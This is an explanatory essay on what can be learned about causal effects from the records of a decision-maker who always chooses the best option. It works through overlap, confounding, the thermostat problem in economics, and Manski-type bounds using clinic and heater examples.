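# What can be learned from the records of a decision-maker who always chooses the best option

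## Decision records and what they leave out

A decision record is a list of past cases that shows, for each one, what the decision-maker knew, which option they took and what happened afterwards. Hospitals, banks and online shops keep such lists, and the people who analyse them usually want to know what would have happened under a different choice, which the lists do not show. Standard methods in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with this question, rely on similar cases in which different decisions were made, but some decision-makers' records contain very few of these. An optimal chooser always takes the option with the highest expected value given what they know. They never take an option they consider worse, so the list contains no outcomes for that option.

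### A clinic with two drugs

Suppose a clinic treats one illness with two drugs and records each patient's type (A or B, from a blood test), which drug they received, and whether they recovered. Of 1,000 patients, 600 are type A, and the doctors gave all of them drug 1. The doctors had no settled view on how to treat the 400 type B patients and gave them whatever the pharmacy had in stock, so 300 received drug 1 and 100 received drug 2. The table shows this record alongside two accounts of how well the drugs work, World P and World Q.

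| Type and drug | Patients | Recovered | True recovery rate in World P | True recovery rate in World Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, drug 1 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 70% |
| A, drug 2 | 0 | – | 50% | 90% |
| B, drug 1 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 60% |
| B, drug 2 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

The doctors are right about type A in World P, but in World Q their usual choice leads to 20 fewer recoveries per 100 type A patients than the other drug would. Both worlds produce the same record because they differ only in a row that contains no patients. Moving the whole clinic from drug 1 to drug 2 would lower the recovery rate by 4 percentage points in World P and raise it by 20 in World Q, so the record is not enough to determine even the direction of the average effect.

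Even with 600 million type A patients, the analyst would know the 70% to several decimal places, but the row below it would still be empty. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" for this kind of problem in 1949. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, quote his distinction between errors due to a finite sample and limits that hold "even from an infinite number of observations". Their own definition amounts to listing every world that the assumptions allow, keeping those that would produce the record, and working out the quantity of interest in each. If the answer is always the same, the quantity is identified. Otherwise, the record at best narrows the quantity to a set of values, and the edges of that set are its bounds. Identification is a property of a particular quantity rather than of a whole record. In the clinic, the effect of drug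 1 on type A is identified, but the effect of drug 2 on type A is not.

*Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024) points out that analysts need assumptions of this sort whichever estimation method they use. A toy example in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* shows how a model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Patients start at level 0 or 1, the treatment adds one to the level, and nobody in the observed data gets the treatment. A formula that predicts the right final level for every untreated patient and zero for every treated one makes no errors on this record, but it would be wrong about every patient who was treated.

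### The vocabulary

The context, $X$, is what the record holds about a case before the decision. Here it is just the patient type. $D$ is the drug given. Each patient has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ is whether they would recover on drug 1, and $Y(2)$ is whether they would recover on drug 2. Both are defined for every patient, whichever drug the doctor gave, but the record holds only one of them, $Y$, the outcome on the drug given. Atan, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Learning Optimal Policies from Observational Data*, note that machine-learning researchers call this "bandit feedback", after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees a payout only from the arm they pulled.

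The logging policy is the rule, possibly random, that produced the recorded decisions. The clinic's policy is to give drug 1 for type A and whichever drug is in the stock room for type B. The propensity is the probability that the logging policy takes a given option in a given context. For type A, it is 1 for drug 1 and 0 for drug 2. For type B, it is 0.75 for drug 1 and 0.25 for drug 2. Overlap is the condition that every option of interest has a propensity above zero in every relevant context. The clinic has overlap for type B but not for type A.

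A propensity depends on which columns the record has. On any given morning, the doctor had no choice but to use what was in stock, so each type B decision was in a sense fixed in advance. The propensity is still 0.25 because nobody recorded the stock. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) constructs a population in which a hidden trait fixes every assignment, but the propensity is one half for everyone. Comparisons in that population are correct only because the hidden trait happens to be exactly balanced across patients with different potential outcomes. The paper describes this as a knife-edge case and recommends scepticism towards such cases in practice.

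Confounding occurs when something missing from the record affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the pharmacy story is false, and the type B doctors were considering frailty when they chose a drug. Of the 400 type B patients, 200 are frail and all got drug 1, while the 200 robust patients were split evenly between the drugs. Suppose the drugs are equally good, so that half of the frail patients and 80% of the robust ones recover on either drug. Then 180 of the 300 patients on drug 1 recover (100 frail and 80 robust), as do 80 of the 100 on drug 2. These figures match the table exactly, but drug 2's 20-point advantage in type B would be entirely due to which patients got it.

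### Two conditions for reading an effect from a record

The usual route from record to effect needs no confounding given the context, and it needs overlap. (Statisticians also call these unconfoundedness, or ignorability, and positivity.) For a patient type $x$ and a drug $d$, the argument takes one line:

$$E[Y(d)\mid X=x] \;=\; E[Y(d)\mid X=x,\,D=d] \;=\; E[Y\mid X=x,\,D=d].$$

The left side is the quantity we want, the recovery rate if every patient of type $x$ took drug $d$. The first equals sign assumes no confounding, which means that patients of the same type who did and did not get the drug would recover at the same average rate if they all took it. The second assumes consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the drug given. The right side is an ordinary average over rows of the record, and overlap guarantees that those rows exist. The average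 for type B and drug 2 is 80 out of 100, but the average for type A and drug 2 is undefined because no type A patient in the record took drug 2.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, use a second form of the argument, which weights each outcome by the propensity. Write $p_d(x)$ for the propensity of drug $d$ in type $x$, and let $1\{D=d\}$ equal 1 for patients who got drug $d$ and 0 for the rest. Then

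$$E\left[\frac{Y\cdot 1\{D=d\}}{p_d(x)}\,\middle|\,X=x\right] \;=\; \frac{E[Y(d)\mid X=x]\cdot p_d(x)}{p_d(x)} \;=\; E[Y(d)\mid X=x].$$

The middle step can split the average of a product into a product of averages because there is no confounding. The division requires overlap. For drug 2 in type B, 80 recoveries among all 400 patients is an average of 0.20, and dividing by the propensity of 0.25 gives 0.80, as before. For drug 2 in type A, both the average and the propensity are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

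To estimate a drug's cure rate for the whole clinic, the analyst averages its cure rates for each patient type, weighted by the types' true proportions. Drug 1 given to everyone would cure 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 60% = 66%. The analyst can't do the same calculation for drug 2, because no type A patients in the records got it. Comparing everyone who got drug 1 (600 recoveries in 900, or 67%) with everyone who got drug 2 (80%) is misleading. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that this raw comparison averages over two different mixes of context, which here means patient type. Two thirds of the drug 1 group are type A, compared with none of the drug 2 group.

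Some of the conditions are easier to check than others. An analyst can look for overlap by counting rows. The absence of confounding depends on things the record does not hold, and *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) calls it fundamentally untestable from observational data alone. Consistency cannot be tested from the record alone either, and it is sometimes in doubt. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* acknowledges that "attendance" covers different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual, so it is unclear which single treatment the estimated effect belongs to.

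Even the row count needs interpreting, because a row can be empty by rule or by chance. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, give examples of both from stroke care. Guidelines generally rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke, so more data will not fill that gap. A particular registry may also have no patients aged between 70 and 73 who had a clot removed surgically, although such patients were eligible, and more data would help there. The gaps in an optimal chooser's records are of the first kind. For these, the paper advises narrowing the question to the patients for whom overlap holds. At the clinic, this means reporting an effect for type B and making no claim about type A.

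Correcting for confounding can also make overlap fail. In the story above, adding a frailty column removes the false advantage among robust type B patients, 80% of whom recover on either drug. But the column also shows that every frail patient got drug 1, so overlap now fails for them. Churilov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that analysts have to work through by trying alternative models. Each added column makes the trade-off worse because it divides the patients into smaller groups.

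Cai and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient for identification but not strictly necessary. The exact requirement is that any two worlds the assumptions allow must agree on the average outcome, differ in their mix of contexts, or differ somewhere in the visible part of the record. Worlds P and Q do none of these. An extra assumption can fix this by ruling out worlds. If we assume, for instance, that drug 2 adds the same 20 points in type A as in type B, then its recovery rate in type A is 90% and World Q is the true one, but the 90% is only as credible as that assumption.

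### Three questions to put to a record

So far, the question has been what an option does. Answering it for type A requires comparing two drugs in the same patients, which in turn requires recorded outcomes and overlap for both drugs.

It is often easier to learn how well another decision rule would perform. Atan and colleagues define a rule's value as the expected outcome of the option it picks, averaged over contexts. The rule "drug 1 for type A, drug 2 for type B" has a value of 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% = 74%, while the clinic's own practice achieved 68%. If the pharmacy story is true, the record is therefore enough to establish a gain of 6 points, even though the effect of drug 2 on type A remains unknown. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a rule requires overlap only for the options the rule would take.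 "Drug 2 for everyone" does not meet this requirement, and its value is 62% in World P but 86% in World Q. Oberst and colleagues give the example of high blood pressure, for which they cite a count of more than 471 treatment guidelines. Hospital records can be used to judge one of those guidelines only for the kinds of patient whose doctors sometimes followed it.

Regret is the total value lost compared with always taking the truly best option. In World P, the best rule is the 74% one, and the clinic's regret over its 1,000 patients is 60 recoveries. In World Q, the best rule is drug 2 for everyone, and the regret is 180 recoveries. From the record, we can find a rule that beats the clinic's practice, but we can't tell how far that practice falls short of the best. Athey and Wager (2018), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, instead measure regret per case and against the best rule in a permitted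 class, which might exclude rules that break a budget or are too complicated for ambulance crews to apply. With every rule permitted, regret by their measure is 6 percentage points in World P and 18 in World Q.

Working out what the decision-maker was trying to achieve is a different problem, and often the only data are its actions. Without the recovery column, the clinic's record lists only types and drugs. The task is then to infer the reward function, which assigns a number to each action or state according to how good it is for the decision-maker. Inferring this function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Six hundred identical prescriptions fit a clinic that wants recoveries and believes it is in World P, but they fit equally well a clinic that wants to save money and finds drug 1 cheaper, or one that wants to avoid a side effect of drug 2.

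Putting the recovery column back would not settle the matter, because an analyst must already know something about either the clinic's aim or the drugs' effects to learn about the other from the record. An analyst who knew that the clinic wanted recoveries and understood its drugs could rule out World Q, but not the worlds in which drug 2 cures 10% or 69% of type A patients. An analyst who knew from elsewhere that World Q was true could conclude that the clinic, if well informed, was after something besides recoveries.

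## How optimal choice hides the effect of a decision

The clinic's record had no type A patients on drug 2 because the doctors relied only on the blood test and always chose the same drug for the same result. Many optimal choosers vary their actions more than that, and their records can mislead an analyst more than missing data would. Some choosers act on information that nobody records, so patients who look identical on paper get different drugs. Others keep adjusting their actions to cancel whatever would push the outcome off target, so the action varies constantly but seems to have no effect.

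### When the record holds everything the chooser knew

A chooser who knows only the context $X$ always takes the same option in a given context. That option's propensity is 1 and every other option's is 0, so overlap fails in every context.

The exception is a tie. The doctors thought the two drugs equally promising for type B, so the drug a patient got could depend on what the pharmacy had in stock. An analyst can use that variation, but ties occur where the chooser thinks the decision matters least. If the pharmacy story is true, the doctors were wrong about type B by 20 points. Their mistake let the analyst detect the difference between the drugs, but it also meant that some patients got the worse one.

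### When the chooser knew more than the record holds

Imagine another clinic with 1,000 patients of a single recorded type. Half of them have a sensitive stomach, which the doctors ask about but don't write down. Drug 1 cures 40% of the patients with a sensitive stomach and 80% of the others. Drug 2 cures 70% of those with a sensitive stomach and 50% of the others. The doctors know this and give each patient the better drug, so the record shows 500 patients on drug 1, of whom 400 recovered, and 500 on drug 2, of whom 350 recovered.

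Nothing about this record looks wrong. Both drugs have a propensity of 0.5, and the comparison favours drug 1 by 10 points. In fact, either drug would cure 60% if all 1,000 patients took it. The 10 points are the sum of two differences:

$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=2] \;=\; \underbrace{E[Y(1)-Y(2)\mid D=1]}_{\text{gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{E[Y(2)\mid D=1]-E[Y(2)\mid D=2]}_{\text{baseline}}.$$

The gain is what drug 1 adds for the patients who got it, or 80 − 50 = 30 points. The baseline is how much better those patients would do on drug 2 than the patients who actually got drug 2, or 50 − 70 = −20 points. When doctors steered frail patients towards drug 1 and the drugs were equally good, the two groups differed only in this baseline. When doctors sort patients by gain, the gain differs between the groups too, so even an analyst who somehow learned the 30-point gain could not apply it to the patients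 on drug 2, who would have done 30 points worse on drug 1.

Adding a column for sensitive stomachs would remove the confounding, but it would also remove the overlap, as the frailty column did for the frail patients at the first clinic. Here, no patients would be left to compare.

When a decision-maker always chooses the best option, then for the outcome they care about, either overlap fails or there is confounding, whichever variables are recorded. If there is overlap, they sometimes choose option 1 and sometimes option 2 in the same context. Setting ties aside, if their judgement is right on average, option 1 has a positive average gain over option 2 in the cases where they chose it and a negative one in the cases where they chose option 2. Without confounding, those averages would be equal. Their signs still put bounds on the effect, because they rule out the possibility that the option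 not taken would have done better on average.

### When the chooser cancels disturbances

Let $Y$ be the distance of an outcome from its target, such as the temperature of a room relative to 20 degrees. Let $X$ be the size of the action, such as the power of a heater, and let $b$ be the effect of one unit of it. Everything else that moves the outcome is the disturbance $D$. The chooser can forecast one part of it, $S$, but not the remainder, $e$:

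$$Y = bX + D, \qquad D = S + e.$$

The forecast error $e$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $S$. (If it were correlated, $S$ would help to predict it, and the chooser would already have put that into the forecast.) Someone who wants $Y$ as close to zero as possible, in the sense of the smallest expected square, faces

$$E[Y^2\mid S] = (bX+S)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

They can do nothing about the last term. They can make the squared bracket zero by setting $X=-S/b$, and then $Y=e$. An analyst who regresses $Y$ on $X$, fitting the straight line that best predicts one from the other, gets a slope of

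$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} \;=\; \frac{-\mathrm{Cov}(S,e)/b}{\mathrm{Var}(S)/b^2} \;=\; 0.$$

The slope is zero whatever $b$ is. If a kilowatt warms the room by 2 degrees, the householder uses 3 kilowatts on a night when the room would otherwise be 6 degrees too cold, and 1 kilowatt when it would be 2 degrees too cold. If a kilowatt adds only half a degree, they use 12 and 4. The room stays near 20 degrees either way, so the heater appears to have no effect. Leaving out the confounder $S$ biases the slope by $-b$, which exactly cancels the true slope, $b$.

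Recording $S$ replaces the bias with a failure of overlap, because only one value of $X$ ever occurs with each value of $S$. The two columns are collinear, since $X=-S/b$. If the analyst fits $Y=\beta X+\gamma S$, the fitted value is $(\gamma-\beta/b)S$, and every pair with $\gamma=\beta/b$ fits equally well. These pairs include the true one, $\beta=b$ and $\gamma=1$, but also $\beta=\gamma=0$, which would mean that neither the heater nor the weather affects the room.

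An analyst who knew from another source how the weather affects an unheated room could pick out the right pair, but would be assuming that the householder had judged the heater correctly.

### Kennaway's simulations and the faithfulness assumption

A controller can produce the same pattern without forecasting anything. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a device that responds only to the gap between the outcome and its target, changing its action at a rate proportional to that gap. The outcome is the action plus a disturbance. The disturbance drifts over about a second, while the device settles within about a hundredth of a second. Over a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the disturbance varied 23 times as much as the outcome.

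The action and the disturbance each had a direct causal link to the outcome, but their correlations with it were only 0.002 and 0.043. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because signals this smooth contain far fewer independent readings than their million time steps. The action and the disturbance had no direct causal link to each other, and the device cannot measure the disturbance, yet the correlation between them was −0.999.

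The zero has a different source here than in the heater derivation. In this device, the outcome is, up to a constant, the rate of change of the action. For any quantity $x$ that stays within limits, the product of $x$ and its rate of change averages to zero over a long run, because $\int x\,\dot{x}\,dt$ is the change in $x^2/2$ between the start and end of the run.

Kennaway also let the analyst measure 90% of the disturbance's variance. The action and the whole disturbance add up to the outcome exactly, but the sum of the action and the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the outcome. This is because the standard deviation of the unmeasured part was about seven times that of the outcome. Better control lowers the correlation further, since it leaves less variation in the outcome. In another run the target varied too, and the correlation between action and outcome rose to 0.72.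 Even then, with target and disturbance varying equally, a regression of outcome on action would give a slope of about half the true effect.

These results are a problem for causal discovery, the attempt to work out which variables influence which from their correlations. Its methods generally assume faithfulness, roughly the principle that there is no causation without correlation. More exactly, a correlation between two variables, with or without holding others fixed, is zero only if the layout of the causal arrows forces it to be. The usual defence is that effects along different paths could cancel only if their strengths happened to match, which has probability zero if the strengths are drawn at random. This defence doesn't apply when a decision-maker chooses the strengths. The householder adjusts the heater so that the weather's effect through it cancels the weather's direct effect,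 and would turn down a stronger heater to keep them cancelling. Kennaway calls these violations of faithfulness robust because neither changing the parameters nor collecting more data removes them.

The heater with a forecast violates faithfulness even though it contains no feedback loop. Most standard methods exclude loops from the start, as Kennaway acknowledges, but that does not rule out cases like this one. Kennaway also checked a weaker assumption, triangle faithfulness, which other researchers had proposed as a way to detect from the data when full faithfulness fails. In the wandering-target example, this assumption requires twelve particular correlations to be non-zero, but six of them were zero. According to Kennaway, the data from each example are faithful to some causal graph, but not to the real one, so an algorithm could return a wrong graph without any warning. These results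 come from simulation and theory, and the paper leaves open how much the problem affects analyses of real data.

### The same problem in economic policy

Economists met this problem when they argued about whether governments had steadied their economies. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, traces the dispute to work by Milton Friedman in 1953, which assessed policy by the correlation between its effects and what national income would have been without it. In 1963 Kareken and Solow objected to Friedman that a perfectly successful monetary policy would show zero correlation between changes in money and economic activity. In a later British version of the dispute, Prest argued in 1968 that the correlation between public spending and the use of industrial capacity was evidence about how well policy worked, and Worswick replied that one could infer little or nothing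 from it.

Peston took Worswick's side with a small model. Next period's output depends on this period's output $Z_t$, this period's spending $U_t$ and random shocks, one of which lingers:

$$Z_{t+1} = aZ_t + U_t + c\,e_t + e_{t+1}.$$

Both variables are deviations from their averages. The best rule is $U_t=-(a+c)Z_t$. It leaves output equal to the latest shock, so spending is uncorrelated with the output it was meant to influence. Peston then let the government follow any rule $U_t=hZ_t$ that keeps the economy stable. The table shows the results for $a=0.8$ and $c=0.3$.

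| Spending rule | Variance of output | Correlation of spending with next period's output |
|---|---|---|
| No policy ($h=0$) | 4.4 | – |
| Too timid ($h=-0.6$) | 1.3 | −0.44 |
| Best ($h=-1.1$) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Too strong ($h=-1.4$) | 1.1 | +0.34 |
| Wrong direction ($h=+0.1$) | 8.6 | +0.93 |

In this model, one unit of spending always adds one unit to next period's output, yet the correlation can be negative, zero or positive. It can be positive under a rule that removes three quarters of the variance and also under one that nearly doubles it. Peston concluded that "signs are no help at all", which is slightly too strong. His printed formula for the correlation omits the sign of $h$. With the sign restored, as in the table, the correlation is negative only when policy helps but does too little.

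The economist Nick Rowe gave the argument its popular form in a post on the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative. In his example, a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver keep a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down while the speed stays the same, so the passenger wrongly concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. Henry Farrell, who quoted the post at length in the Washington Monthly, applied the argument to election campaigns. Campaign staff respond to bad conditions, so an action that often precedes defeat may have been the best one available to a candidate who was already in trouble.

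Rowe called the idea "Milton Friedman's thermostat", although Kareken and Solow had made the point against Friedman, whose own claim was narrower. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, argued that the US central bank had acquired a reasonably good, though not perfect, thermostat around 1985. While velocity (the rate at which money changes hands) rose until 1997, the bank held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the bank raised money growth to 7.5%, and inflation stayed low throughout. The article contains no argument about correlation or regression. Friedman also didn't need the calm years to show that money matters, because he had the decades before 1985, when in his view erratic money growth had driven prices up and down.

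The earlier decades matter because a steady speed is equally compatible with a pedal that isn't connected to anything. The passenger needs some reason besides the steady speed to think the pedal works. The driver's behaviour is one, since a driver who knew that the pedal did nothing would not press it.

### Imperfect control

Nobody controls anything perfectly, so some correlation may survive in real data. Whether it does, and whether it is useful, depends on how the chooser is imperfect.

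Poor foresight doesn't help the analyst, because $Y=e$ however large $e$ is. If the chooser can forecast only a tenth of the variance of the disturbance, the outcome varies almost as much as it would with no control, but the slope is still zero. This is true however the chooser makes the forecast. Let $I$ be everything the chooser knows. If the average of $Y$ given $I$ were above or below zero, a different action would bring it closer, so the best action leaves $E[Y\mid I]=0$. The action depends only on $I$, and therefore $E[XY]=0$. Rowe makes the same point about the driver: gusts of wind change the speed, but they are uncorrelated with anything the driver could see, and so with the pedal.

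Misjudgement produces a correlation, but a misleading one. Suppose the chooser makes $k$ times the right response, so that $X=-kS/b$. Then $Y=(1-k)S+e$, and the slope of $Y$ on $X$ is $-b(1-k)/k$. If a driver presses the pedal 80% as far as the hill requires, the slope is $-0.25b$, and the passenger would conclude that the pedal slows the car down. If the driver presses it 125% as far, the slope is $+0.2b$, which has the right sign but is a fifth of the right size. Recording the hills still doesn't help, because the pedal position remains an exact multiple of the hill's steepness.

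An optimal chooser will also hold back deliberately if acting carries a penalty. With a penalty of $\lambda X^2$ added to $Y^2$, the best action is $X=-bS/(b^2+\lambda)$, and the regression slope is $-\lambda/b$. This slope always has the wrong sign, and its size depends on how heavily the chooser weighs the penalty. A similar problem arises in current monetary economics. The Phillips curve is a relation in which inflation rises as output rises relative to the economy's potential. McLeay and Tenreyro, in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, assume that the curve holds and consider a central bank that wants to keep inflation near its target and output near potential. Such a bank aims for higher inflation when output is low, which creates a negative correlation between inflation and output and obscures the curve's upward slope. McLeay and Tenreyro also discuss ways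 around the problem and report evidence of a robust curve in US data.

Slips of the hand are much more useful. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a householder who measures the temperature outside every morning and then sets the heating, doing both a little carelessly. If the slip is $u$, unrelated to everything else, then $X=-S/b+u$ and $Y=bu+e$. Among days with the same $S$, the action varies only because of $u$, so a regression of $Y$ on both $X$ and $S$ recovers $b$ exactly, given enough data. Rowe's claim that watching an unskilled driver doesn't help is about a different kind of imperfection. His driver misjudges the hills or can't foresee the wind, whereas this householder's hand slips. The householder's record must also contain $S$. Without it, the slope is $b$ times the share of the action's variance that comes from slips, so if slips make up 1% of the variance,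 the heater appears to have 1% of its true effect. Deliberate randomisation means adding $u$ on purpose and recording it.

A careful chooser rarely slips by chance, but limits on the action can also be informative. Rowe suggests watching a very steep hill, where the car slows down even with the pedal on the floor. The pedal is now fixed while the gradient varies, so the passenger can see how much speed the car loses for each degree of gradient. On gentler hills, the passenger has already seen how much further the driver presses the pedal to offset each degree. Dividing the speed lost per degree by the extra pedal per degree gives the pedal's effect on speed, provided that the driver fully offsets the gentler hills and that effects are proportional on both steep and gentle roads.

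### Checks to run on a record

The usual first step is to estimate propensities by fitting a model that predicts the option from the context, and to look for values near 0 or 1. Oberst and colleagues keep the contexts in which every option's propensity exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. They also require the record to contain enough cases like the one in question, because a fitted model can give a propensity of 0.4 for a kind of patient nobody has ever seen. Their algorithm then describes the remaining region in short rules that a clinician can read. For a continuous action such as heating power, the equivalent check is how well the recorded context predicts the action. If the fit is nearly perfect, the action hardly varies among cases with the same context, so there are no different actions to compare.

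Effective sample size condenses the propensity weights into one number. When an analyst evaluates a new rule, the weight $w_i$ is one over the propensity for cases that match the rule and zero for the rest. The effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

or roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. For the rule "drug 1 for type A, drug 2 for type B" at the first clinic, 600 patients have a weight of 1 and 100 have a weight of 4. The effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/2{,}200\approx 455$, although 700 patients match the rule.

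Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this measure, the effective sample size, on rules that treat a fixed share of people with the highest scores, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. As the logging policy agreed less with the rule under evaluation, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the cases to 42% and then 19%, and the share of test settings in which the weighted estimate was off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 13% and then 32%. The measure is therefore a fair guide to which of several records to trust, but a poor guide to which of several rules to trust on a single record. In that second use, its median rank correlation with the error was only −0.11, whereas a reliable measure would be close to −1. Li's cut-off for a worrying value, 36% of the cases, did not carry over to other datasets.

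The measure also depends on accurate propensities. With exact propensities, a setting with a large error had an 85% chance of having a lower effective sample size than a setting without one. The chance was 84% with propensities from a flexible model and 54% with a simple logistic model, about as good as a coin toss. When Li used the overall treatment rate as everyone's propensity, it fell to 5%, so the measure almost always ranked the two settings in the wrong order.

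Li built all these logging policies artificially and never let a propensity fall below 0.02, so the benchmark contains nothing as bad as an optimal chooser's record. On such a record, the effective sample size can look reassuring because its formula does not count cases that never occurred. If the chooser and the new rule agree on 60% of cases, those cases have a weight of 1, the others have a weight of 0, and the effective sample size is 60% of the total. A simple safeguard is to check the average weight, which should be close to 1 when overlap holds. In this example it is 0.6, and for "drug 2 for everyone" at the first clinic it is 0.4, the share of patients who are type B.

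None of these checks can detect knowledge that the chooser had and the record lacks. The second clinic passes them all, but the variation in its treatment should raise suspicion, because an optimal chooser has no reason to treat identical cases differently. The analyst should ask why the treatments differed. A stock shortage or a staff rota is a good answer, while "clinical judgement" suggests that patients were sorted by something unrecorded. Outside results can also reveal such knowledge. If a randomised trial in similar patients found that each drug cured 60%, and the clinic's doctors cured 75% by using both, they must have known something about which patient needed which drug.

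An outcome that stays steady when it should change is a sign that a chooser is cancelling disturbances. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which the investigator applies a disturbance that should affect the outcome by a known physical route and is small and slow enough for a controller to handle. If the outcome barely moves, the investigator looks for something else that moved in the opposite direction, which is a candidate for the controller's action. For example, a candle placed near a room thermostat leaves the thermostat at the same temperature but makes the rest of the room colder. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might wrongly assume that the furnace itself detects candles.

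## What can be concluded when the decision never varied

At the first clinic, every type A patient got drug 1, and 70% of them recovered. If the doctors wanted their patients to recover and knew how well each drug worked, their choice is evidence that drug 2 would cure no more than 70% of these patients.

From the record alone, the value of "drug 2 for everyone" could be anything from 32% to 92%. With the inequality, it is at most 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% = 74%, which is also the value of "drug 1 for type A, drug 2 for type B". No rule based on the blood test can beat 74%, so the analyst knows the best rule and that the clinic's regret is 60 recoveries. This conclusion depends on trusting the doctors, who were wrong about type B.

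### From a choice to an interval

Suppose a record contains outcomes between 0 and 1. The chooser treated 60% of cases, with an average outcome of 0.8, and left 40% untreated, with an average of 0.5. Write $D=1$ for treated cases and $D=0$ for untreated ones. The averages we would see if everyone were treated, or if nobody were, are

$$E[Y(1)] = 0.6\times 0.8 + 0.4\times E[Y(1)\mid D=0],$$

$$E[Y(0)] = 0.4\times 0.5 + 0.6\times E[Y(0)\mid D=1].$$

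The last term in each line is missing from the record. Without further assumptions it can be anything from 0 to 1, so $E[Y(1)]$ lies between 0.48 and 0.88, and $E[Y(0)]$ between 0.20 and 0.80. The average effect of treatment, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, therefore lies between 0.48 − 0.80 = −0.32 and 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68. This interval has a width of 1 whatever the data, so it always includes zero.

Now suppose the chooser is optimal. On average, the untreated cases would have done no better with treatment, so $E[Y(1)\mid D=0]$ is at most 0.5. The treated cases would have done no better without it, so $E[Y(0)\mid D=1]$ is at most 0.8. Both $E[Y(1)]$ and $E[Y(0)]$ now have a ceiling of 0.68, and the average effect lies between 0.48 − 0.68 = −0.20 and 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48. In general, if $p$ is the share treated and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the recorded averages with and without treatment,

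$$-(1-p)\,m_0 \;\le\; E[Y(1)-Y(0)] \;\le\; p\,m_1.$$

The width of this interval is $p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$, the average outcome in the record. Optimality is therefore most informative when outcomes are poor, because if the best option turned out poorly, the other can't have been good either. If outcomes averaged 0.1, the interval for the effect would be a tenth as wide as the outcome scale.

If the decision-maker used both options, and both sometimes worked, the average effect of treatment could still be negative or positive. Suppose instead that they treated everyone, and the average outcome was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without assumptions, the average effect lies between −0.2 and 0.8. If they always chose the best option, it lies between 0 and 0.8, so the analyst knows that treatment does no harm on average but not whether it does any good.

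All of this holds even with confounding. At the second clinic, the doctors sorted patients by a stomach complaint they never recorded. The optimal-choice interval for drug 1's advantage there runs from −35 to +40 points, which is wide but includes the true difference of zero.

Both kinds of interval go back to the economist Charles Manski. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) uses the no-assumption version and credits it to his work of 1990 and 2003. *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model* (Mourifié, Henry and Méango, 2012) refers readers to his 2007 book for the version that assumes optimal choice.

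### The Roy model

The Roy model takes its name from a 1951 article on earnings. In the model, each person has skills for two kinds of work and takes the one that pays them more, so the wages recorded in each occupation come only from people who earn more there than they would in the other. Economists have since applied the model to migration, union membership and the choice of surgical procedure.

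The version that Mourifié and colleagues analyse assumes that people know exactly how they would fare under each option. This is a stronger assumption than optimal choice, which only requires choosing the option with the highest expected value given what the chooser knows. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (2013) defines an optimal rule in the weaker sense, and shows that extra information about people can't lower the average outcome such a rule achieves. At the second clinic, doctors who knew nothing about their patients' stomachs could have cured 60% of patients, and the actual doctors cured 75%. Doctors who knew exactly how each patient would respond to each drug would have cured 86%, assuming that responses to the two drugs are independent among patients with the same kind of stomach.

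Perfect foresight makes failures very informative when the only outcomes are success and failure. Someone who could have succeeded with either option would have picked one that worked, so anyone who failed would have failed with both. Three statements follow:

$$P(\text{fails either way}) = P(Y=0),$$

$$P(\text{succeeds only if treated}) \le P(Y=1,\,D=1),$$

$$P(\text{succeeds only if untreated}) \le P(Y=1,\,D=0).$$

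If the outcomes in the worked example are successes and failures, 48% of all cases are treated successes and 20% are untreated successes. The other 32% would have failed either way. At most 48% needed the treatment to succeed and at most 20% needed to avoid it, which gives the same interval for the average effect, −0.20 to 0.48. Mourifié and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every combination of values within them could have produced the record, so the same data cannot narrow them without another assumption.

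Foresight adds information about individuals. If the chooser had foresight, the treatment would save at most 0.48/0.80 = 60% of the people who would fail without treatment. A chooser who only maximised expected value could have left the same record even if the treatment would save all of them.

The extra conclusions are wrong if the foresight was imperfect. At the second clinic, 250 patients did not recover, and perfect foresight would imply that neither drug could have cured them. If responses to the two drugs were independent, 110 of them would have recovered on the other drug. The interval for the average effect is safer because it requires only that the average gain in each group not be negative.

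The same reasoning works for wages. Anyone who earns less than $40,000 in the field that pays them more would also earn less than that in the other. Peterson introduced bounds of this kind in 1976, and Mourifié and colleagues tightened them for measures of inequality.

### Testing whether the chooser was optimal

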